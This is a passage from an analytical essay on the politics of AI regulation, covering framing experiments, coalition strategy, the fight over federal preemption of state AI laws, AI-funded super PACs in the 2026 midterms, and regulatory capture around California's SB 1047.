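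### Articles, a talk and a choice of rules

Frames can also change how much the public wants AI and how much it wants governments to control AI, though early results suggested that frames had little effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures and one-sentence texts in a nationally representative American survey. Support for developing AI was 58% with no text, 59% after a sentence about how AI could improve lives, and 55% after a sentence saying it could end humanity.

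Longer texts have larger effects on opinion. In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and gave others one of similar length on its risks. Both covered the same subjects, including health care, schools and public safety. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67, while the one on benefits raised it by 0.24. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, but the one on benefits didn't detectably reduce it.

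These effects may be overestimated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal, each article group lost over a third of its members, leaving the more patient readers. These readers may differ from the rest in what they think of AI, and they are surely easier to influence with an article.

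If the result holds, it counts against Kayser-Bril's theory that executives warn of catastrophe to avoid regulation, because such warnings would make voters more supportive of regulation. The theory could still be right if the executives expect to choose the regulation, or if readers respond differently to extinction than to the mostly everyday risks listed in the article. The result also suggests that companies get little protection from reassuring the public with general good news. Specific good news may work better. In another experiment, people who read that AI was good for the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

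In the same environmental experiment, the message had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. None of these experiments used a chief executive with a financial interest, so they don't show whether audiences discount what such a person says. Much of the suspicion about motives depends on that.

Nate Soares, president of MIRI, is a less commercial messenger. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people, about half of those present (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

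The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The headline result, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, exaggerates the change. People chose among seven bands, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next.

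Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This may be because the experts had heard the arguments before, though two people are weak evidence for any explanation.

The survey had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the arguments. An hour with a confident speaker in a sympathetic room may push people towards the answer he would like, even on an anonymous form. Both researchers were also on stage. The event mostly tested persuasion, since Soares was trying to convince people that extinction is likely. The question closest to framing was whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Before he spoke, 93% already agreed, so overall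 agreement could rise only slightly, although strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

A before-and-after survey can still have comparison groups. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave different groups different packets to read between two surveys. One was a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks, included to check whether a single reading session can shift opinions at all. At Harvard, a second audience listening to a sceptic would have served as a comparison group.

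Frames also have to influence people who already have preferences. To measure some of these preferences, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of imaginary rules for AI. The rules varied in whether they would strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random so that the researchers could work out how much each one mattered.

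People chose a rule aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than one aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the rules' other features. This understates the preference, because it includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both rules had the same aim. When one rule aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak to be statistically significant in China.

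Everyone read the same balanced introduction to AI's benefits and risks, so the study did not test frames, but it does show the existing opinions a frame has to overcome. An American politician who describes AI as a race is arguing against what most of his voters would pick from a list, though a good speech could reverse a 60–40 split. People who thought AI risky preferred safety more strongly, which suggests that warnings could widen the gap, but the same people may simply tend both to worry and to prefer safety.

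Both sides in the distraction dispute could cite this result as support, because the rules were meant to provide safety "against AI harms" in workplaces, policing and war, and a respondent could take those harms to mean a biased camera or a weapon that nobody controls. Legislators also tend to hear from people who are better educated, wealthier and in more senior jobs, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that such people favour safety less strongly than everyone else.

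### Emails to 7,300 offices

Legislators have staff, experts and lobbyists to inform them, so a story or frame might affect them less than it affects the public. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this in late 2021 by working with an AI think tank to email every state legislative office in the United States, more than 7,300 in all.

Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned six versions of the email. A third of the emails told a story, a third offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a third only described the think tank. Within each third, half used a competition frame and half an ethics frame. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another, which they describe in a later article, was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software. Every email invited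 the legislator to a webinar, and the researchers counted who clicked a link, registered or attended.

Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so the absolute differences may be small. If 3% of the roughly 2,430 offices that received the plain email responded, that would be 73 offices. A 28% increase would bring the number to 93, and a 34% increase would bring it to 98. A gap of five offices could easily be chance, and Schiff and Schiff reasonably conclude only that stories work as well as expertise.

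Legislators in both parties were as likely to engage with an email framed around ethics as with one framed around competition. The finding dates from a time when early AI policymaking still appeared bipartisan, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

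A click is quick and private, often comes from a staff member, and commits the legislator to nothing. Someone can click on the story of Robert Williams out of curiosity and still vote against every limit on facial recognition. The stories may also have had an unfair advantage over the plain email, since a link to a wrongful arrest is more tempting than a link to a think tank's website.

An experiment on legislators' positions would be more informative, and it is feasible. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* features the political scientist Adam Zelizer, who worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, chosen at random. He could then compare the legislators' positions on the bills he had briefed them on with their positions on the rest. The bills weren't about AI,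 but a researcher could do the same with an AI bill, describing it to some legislators as protection against discrimination and to others as protection against catastrophe.

Schiff and Schiff's ethics frame was about present harms, so their experiment shows that these could compete with the topic of China for legislators' attention in 2021. They didn't send a story about extinction, so we can't tell whether either topic could compete with that.

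### Who leads, Congress or the public

Legislators may also pick up frames from voters. Schiff looked for this in the tweets from 2017 to 2019 in which he had counted the innovation, ethics and competition frames. After adjusting for trends in each series, he checked whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows the increase in congressional tweets associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets, roughly the difference between an average week and a busy one.

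| Frame | Extra congressional tweets a week | Increase over the average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a busy week of AI tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets about AI. Schiff's second method, which checks whether one group's tweets tend to come before the other's, gave similar results. He concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence on ethics.

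The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Congress could be just as responsive to the public on ethics as on innovation, even though only the estimate for innovation is statistically significant. The p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.4 tweets on each estimate, and the gap between the two estimates is only 0.2. Schiff notes that the estimates for ethics are fairly large and in some cases close to significant. This argument doesn't apply to competition, where the estimate is nearly zero.

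Legislators did tweet more about ethics in those years, from almost none of their AI tweets to about half. Over the same period, the ethics frame rose from 5–6% of public tweets to about 8%, so the public can hardly have driven the change. Journalists may have contributed. The share of *New York Times* articles on AI that used the ethics frame rose from about 70% to over 90%, and Congress tweeted 13.6% more about ethics in weeks when the newspaper's coverage was heavy, though this result wasn't statistically significant either. Academics, campaigners and other legislators may have mattered more, but Schiff didn't measure their influence.

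"The public" here also means people who used the hashtag #AI on Twitter. Many of them were probably promoting a product or a career in technology, and Schiff thinks this explains why they wrote so much about innovation. The data leave out people such as a worker who was rejected by biased hiring software and complained without using the hashtag. Weekly tweet data also can't rule out a common cause, such as a product launch or a scandal that both groups react to.

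State legislators in the field experiment clicked on ethics as readily as on competition, which seems to contradict the tweet data. The tweet estimates are so uncertain that there may be no contradiction. If there is one, it may be because politicians will click privately on a subject they are curious about but don't want to discuss in a public tweet. The experiment and the tweets also come from different years and legislatures.

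Schiff's series ends in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. By then the competition frame had only just grown to a quarter of congressional tweets on AI. His ethics frame also combines safety with bias and rights, so nobody could use his figures to check whether attention to safety reduces attention to bias and rights, or the reverse. No comparable study of who leads whom in Congress covers the years since 2023, when frontier developers and their critics began arguing about extinction in public. No published field experiment has shown legislators an extinction frame and a discrimination frame and recorded how they voted.

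Chueri and Törnberg's collection of parliamentary speeches covers those years and could provide some of the material for a first attempt, although they analysed only the speeches that connected AI with work. A researcher could label every speech about AI by the danger it mentions, then test whether more talk of extinction in one month leads to fewer speeches about bias in the following months. The researcher would need to compare the number of speeches rather than percentages. If a parliament makes ten speeches about bias in March, then ten about bias and thirty about extinction in April, the share about bias falls from 100% to 25% even though the number stays the same.

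## How frames build and split coalitions

A frame can change the result of a vote without changing most legislators' opinions, because it only has to sway one group. The political scientist William Riker argued that a side that keeps losing should stop repeating its case and add a new dimension to the dispute that divides the winners. In his account of slavery, his main example, politicians who kept losing to the Democrats on economic questions turned to slavery in the western territories, which northern and southern Democrats could not agree about, and this eventually split the majority.

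Suppose three equal blocs are voting on an AI rule. Bloc A supports it. Blocs B and C oppose it as a burden on business, so it fails by two to one. But the rule would also let states enforce their own standards, and C likes that. C scores the rule −2 on markets and +3 on state authority. If state authority has weight w and markets have the rest, Chong and Druckman's weighted sum gives C's attitude as

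3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

C's attitude is positive when w is above 0.4. At w = 0.3, it is −0.5 and the rule fails. At w = 0.5, it is +0.5 and the rule passes by two to one, even though C still thinks the rule is bad for business and neither A nor B has changed position.

The side that is now losing can respond by raising another dimension. Suppose it persuades C to consider competition with China, and C scores the rule −3 on that dimension. If China gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two dimensions get 0.4 each, the sum is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, and C goes back to opposing the rule. A new dimension can also hurt the side that raises it. For example, some members of A may distrust state governments and have supported the rule for other reasons.

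A politician who starts talking about children halfway through a losing fight is doing what Riker would predict. She may also have worried about children all along and found that people had started listening.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Coalitions of mixed motives are usually called "bootleggers and Baptists", a name the economist Bruce Yandle gave them in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same laws because they stopped legal sellers from competing with them that day. A politician could accept help from both groups and mention only the Baptists.

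Finding a bootlegger in a coalition doesn't show that the Baptists are insincere, though people often use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" as an accusation. The bootlegger joins for the profit and would join whether or not the Baptists were sincere. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that a campaign group believes what it says, and an 80% chance that a company which gains from the group's proposal would support it, whether or not the group is sincere. After the company joins, the chance that the group is sincere is (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8), which is still 70%.

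The exception is a group that exists only because the company funds it. In that case, it helps to check what its members said before the funding began.

The two partners also disagree on the details. Baptists would support an amendment that put more bootleggers in prison, which the bootleggers would oppose. An outsider can therefore learn more about a company's motives from how it reacts to amendments than from who its allies are.

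In 2019 Idaho passed one of the first American laws on algorithms, which regulated software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The law had both kinds of supporter. Jacobson and colleagues found that the head of the American Bail Coalition helped to draft the bill and testified for it. The coalition's members insure bail, and they lose business when software helps courts release people without it. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union also testified, describing a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions. We can't infer from the bail industry's profits whether either of them cared about civil liberties. The bill also had an opponent who acted on belief. The state's association of defence lawyers thought cash bail was more unfair than any algorithm.

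### Shopping for a quiet policy field

The Idaho bill's supporters first warned of racial bias. When opponents disputed that, the Republican sponsor argued for transparency instead, complaining that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators then removed a requirement that the software be free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is an established field such as policing or insurance, with its own experts, lobbyists and party loyalties. AI could belong to many of these fields, so people who want an AI law can place it in whichever one is least divided. In Idaho they presented the bill as being about government software in general, which divided legislators less than criminal justice did. The researchers studied four cases in three states:

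| Law | What legislators mainly argued about | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, pretrial software | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Notice and consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021, amendment on hiring data | Reporting applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party line |
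| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Police and schools together | Some Republicans in favour |

The two Colorado votes are the most useful comparison, because some Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance law supported the facial recognition law a year later. Combining schools with the police may have helped, but the witnesses also changed. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups faced ten insurance associations, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the restrictions, and only two industry witnesses opposed them. With so few cases, nobody can tell which difference mattered more.

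The researchers also surveyed state legislators, starting in December 2021. Of the 7,355 they emailed, 129 answered (about 2%). Among those who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about methods and uses. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose formal government regulation (67% to 38%) and to think the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits (51% to 18%).

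Only about 43 of the 129 legislators who responded were Democrats, so a gap of less than about 18 points between the parties could easily be chance. The survey is good evidence that the parties disagreed about the police, but weaker evidence that they agreed about anything, since it would have missed a moderate disagreement. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

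According to Jacobson and colleagues, opportunities for bipartisan agreement shrank after 2022 for several reasons. AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, such as race and policing. Developers, whose lobbying had been scattered, became better organised. The early agreements were also partly illusory. A Republican might accept a notice requirement to avoid anything stricter, while a Democrat accepted it as a first step towards something stricter, so they disagreed as soon as someone proposed that next step.

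The change may have started earlier. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. AI bills divided the parties little at first, but by 2022 they were more divisive than the average bill. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, while support for economic development bills had no clear party pattern. The study covers an average of only eight roll calls a year, so a few controversial bills could have produced much of the trend.

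The case studies also cover only bills that became law, so they show how shopping can succeed but not how often people try it and fail.

### Ninety-nine to one

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws has produced the largest coalitions in American AI politics. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Sacks had also pushed for it from the White House.

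The 99–1 vote to remove the ban exaggerates the opposition to it, because the 99 included Ted Cruz, its main champion. Tech Policy Press, citing Politico, reports that Cruz urged the Senate to remove the ban after a compromise collapsed. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

The compromise shows who was in the coalition better than the vote does. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. These included laws on children's online safety and, according to PBS, a Tennessee law against copying artists' voices that Nashville's country music industry had championed. She then withdrew from the agreement, saying the ban could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", which gave each of those groups its own reason to oppose it.

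The country music industry had money at stake, so it was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. Its involvement is not evidence that the parents were insincere.

Inside Privacy lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the ban's opponents. Unions, consumer groups, civil rights groups and faith-based organisations also opposed it. All of them could do so without having any opinion about human extinction. People who feared extinction could join them, since the ban would have stopped states from regulating the most powerful models.

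Republicans who disliked regulation but valued their states' laws were bloc C in the voting example. Axios (2025) reported that some of them thought their states already had good AI laws. They also objected that the ban put popular federal internet grants at risk. Senators who were mainly worried about the grants could have cited state authority because it sounded more respectable, so we can't tell from the vote how many cared about the principle.

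Cruz's compromise was meant to change C's score, whereas Riker's method would have changed its weights. Exempting child-safety laws should have made the ban look less bad for children. The compromise failed because child-safety advocates and Republican governors didn't trust the exemptions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service. Blackburn also cited problems with the wording. Cruz blamed outside interests. To remind Republicans whose side they had joined, he named China, California's Democratic governor and the leader of a teachers' union among those who "hated the moratorium".

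### Four more attempts

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year ban | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Federal law takes priority | Failed |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on developers in three areas | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
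| November 2026 | Rewritten FRONTIER Act | Weaker state laws give way, stronger ones stand | Summary published on 19 November |

After the second failure, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some internet funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, the same pressure that had annoyed senators in July. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed the order.

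The June draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would freeze some state laws in exchange for requiring the largest developers to hire independent auditors every six months. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". These critics could all oppose the draft even though they wanted different things from a federal law.

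Republicans in the states also kept resisting. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that covered both catastrophic risks and chatbots that children might use. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting Republican senator. Many things can affect a local primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning. He and 202 other lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

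The Utah bill also made it harder for the administration to describe state regulation as a Democratic project. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that the White House had warned of "woke" laws in states such as Colorado and New York. Such warnings are subsystem shopping in reverse, where an opponent of a law can place it in the most divided policy area available so that half the legislature will oppose it out of habit.

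### What held the other side together

Supporters of preemption relied on two other frames, the "patchwork" of state laws and the race with China. Sacks used the first when he complained of "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and mentioned 1,200 bills. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, combined the two at a discussion in May 2026, warning that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

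"Patchwork" is a good frame for a coalition because its members can postpone their argument over a national law. A company that would accept one strict national law and a company that wants no law at all can both object to fifty different state laws. They only have to disagree once someone writes the national one. The China frame brings in people with no interest in compliance costs, such as a senator on a defence committee. This side has its Baptists as well, since a libertarian may object to state rules on principle and make no money from AI.

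Hayden, writing for a family-policy institute, tested the patchwork claim by counting the AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. He found 276, but only 33 of them, from 12 states, put specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI. The rest included budgets and rules for government agencies. Sacks's figure of 1,200 bills is therefore a poor measure of the burden, because most bills never become law and most AI laws don't bind AI companies.

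But even a few state laws can be a heavy burden. A company that sells across the country has to follow California's law even if no other state has one, and two laws are enough to conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, gave a better example of such a conflict than Sacks did. On a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

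The CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Without that revenue, the estimate falls to about $39 billion.

The China frame can split this coalition too. It gives a senator a reason to free American developers from state rules, but also a reason to stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China. In November 2026 the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes broad support in both parties.

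Trahan's November rewrite, known as "floor preemption", makes it harder for different groups to unite around the complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws. States could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does, so companies would take on federal duties and still face different rules in different states. The rewrite would not provide a harmonised national approach, which Schruers said on the panel was what mattered, not preemption for its own sake.

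It would also test the opponents. On the same panel, Fiefia wanted states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in one national law. Both men opposed broad preemption, but they would write different bills. To block a law, opponents only have to agree that it is bad, which is probably why this coalition has won so often without passing anything in Congress.

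### Rival funds and a New York primary

The AI industry also spent heavily to influence which legislators were elected. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they name their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. Social welfare groups, or 501(c)(4)s, can keep their donors secret, but political work must be less than half of what they do. Hillier (2026) explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that social welfare groups can give money to super PACs, which hides where the money came from.

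Two networks formed around AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives most of the figures below.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Donors include | Anthropic and Amodei | Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
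| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| New York primary | $15 million for Alex Bores | $8 million against him |

Public First combines bootleggers and Baptists, because its donors include both a developer that might gain from strict rules and people who campaign for AI safety. The motives behind Leading the Future may also be mixed, since its donors have invested in AI companies and may believe that regulation would hold back the country.

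Their largest direct contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in upper Manhattan. Bores, who had written New York's law on the safety of frontier models, lost. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler blame his loss on "Big Tech's coffers", but according to NDTV Profit, the fund supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the fund opposing him. Money may still have hurt him, since attack ads can work better than praise, and voters may have disliked seeing so much AI money on either side. The result is poor evidence that voters rejected his law.

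Leading the Future may have spent $8 million against Bores mainly to influence other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project and opposes the fund, thinks it wanted to frighten them away from AI safety. If so, the spending could have succeeded even if Bores had won, by deterring hundreds of politicians who might otherwise write a similar bill. A researcher could check this by comparing how many such bills legislators introduced before and after June.

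The funds did not divide neatly by party. In March, a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic incumbent in North Carolina, against a progressive challenger. Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, in his primary. A fund that expects to need votes from both parties has reason to work with both, whatever its policy goals.

### The November midterms

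*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the AI funds were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Miller and colleagues found that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

The win rates in the table, 59% for Public First and 85% for Leading the Future, are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. A fund that supports candidates who would have won anyway can report a high success rate, and perhaps gain some goodwill, without changing any results.

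The network did badly in contested races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost. That is consistent with the 41 winners only if she left out the safe seats. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million from a closely linked group. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost in many places that year, and seven of Public First's 17 candidates also lost.

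It did help elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each led work on a major state AI law. They will now vote on whether Congress should override such laws.

More than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. That doesn't mean AI changed their votes, because someone who had always planned to vote Democratic could truthfully give the same answer. The question also combined AI with data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in important races. Candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned on that anger.

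This looks like Riker's added dimension, although nobody needed to plan it. A Republican who likes light regulation may still object to a data centre near his home. By focusing on data centres, Democrats also avoided an argument about whether AI could wipe out humanity. But a voter who objects to a data centre hasn't endorsed safety tests for frontier models, so the winners may have a narrower mandate than they think.

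Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. As Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Trump keeps his veto, so they still can't pass AI laws alone. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need the votes of as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

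Trahan's floor should please state legislators and many Democrats, but Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him. Trump would probably veto a bill that only Democrats support. An alternative is the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Its members say they want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, which combines the safety frame with the competition frame. But they could still split over the first bill that makes them choose between safety and competition.

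### Pacing the Frontier

The companies' staff are harder to place in these coalitions. In July 2026, employees addressed the speed of AI development in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei gave his essay nearly the same title.

An employee can be a bootlegger and a Baptist at once. An employee with shares in the leading developer might gain from a slowdown that kept rivals behind, while one with shares in a company that was catching up might lose from it. Yandle's argument applies to both. A signatory's shares are a reason to look closely at what kind of slowdown they want, but they don't show whether the signatory's fear is sincere.

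A letter from staff can also divide a company in a way that a hostile senator can't, because a developer can lobby against a senator but needs its researchers to keep coming to work. Anthropic had already proposed a coordinated suspension in June, so the dates don't show whether Amodei was following the employees when he called for a slower pace in September.

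## From frames to the wording of laws

A frame changes what a company has to do only when someone writes it into a legal definition, threshold or duty. By then the argument is about individual words, and few people outside the industry and the legislature follow it. Critics who think companies win too many of these arguments call the result regulatory capture.

### Lobbying and capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Capture is therefore only one possible result of lobbying, and a company that persuades a legislator to drop a badly drafted rule hasn't captured anyone. A bad law that a legislature writes without industry influence is a failure of the legislature, not capture, even if some industry benefits.

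Suppose a bill gives developers 24 hours to report a serious incident, and a company persuades legislators to allow 15 days. The extra time will improve the reports if nobody can work out in a day what an AI agent did, but it will harm the public if it lets the same agent break into a second company. The company's letter, its meeting with legislators and the amendment would look the same in either case. To call the change regulatory capture, you first have to decide what the public needed, and people disagree about that. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

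In American arguments about AI, "capture" usually means that big companies ask for strict rules to keep small ones out. Sacks meant this when he accused Anthropic. The academic definition also covers companies that get weak rules, or none.

Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared weak rules. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, 13 with Americans and four with people from the European Union or Britain. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Asked how the industry influences policy, they named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Their examples of agenda-setting included telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, and directing attention to chatbots and image generators and away from AI's use in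 policing and war. Some also worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were becoming the template for regulation.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. Most interviewees also didn't think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet.

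In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim". They searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

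They also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came third and competitiveness fourth. All 11 recurring arguments were for fewer rules, later rules or rules the industry writes for itself, and none was a warning about extinction.

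This is some evidence against the view that companies mainly use fear to capture regulators. The first batch of Reuters articles dates from late 2023 and early 2024, when talk of extinction was widespread. But the researchers are strongly critical of the industry, and may have been less likely to record a call for regulation as an argument for capture.

They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. In Wei and colleagues' terms, they counted attempts at influence, so a former minister taking a job at an AI company counts whether or not any law changed. The counting also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they discussed their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

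Neither study traces a specific sentence through a bill. To do that, one can compare an early draft with the letters companies sent about it and with the final text. A match between a letter and an amendment is evidence of the company's influence, but not proof, because others may have asked for the same change. The evidence is stronger if the request was unusual, the change came soon afterwards, or a legislator admits the connection.

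### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, focused on catastrophe from the start. The version that legislators passed covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or crimes an AI committed largely on its own. Damage of at least $500 million also counted if it came from such a cyberattack or such crimes.

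As of that July, the bill would still have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. It would also have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and allowed the attorney general to sue them before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic wrote to Wiener on 23 July, offering its support if he changed his bill. It wanted him to drop the new agency and punish companies mainly for catastrophes they caused, with much less enforcement beforehand. On 15 August, a committee removed the agency and the threat of perjury, and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, which is unusually clear evidence of influence.

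It is harder to say whether this hurt the public. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules might entrench the wrong ones. It argued that a company that would have to pay heavily for any disaster would look for precautions that worked.

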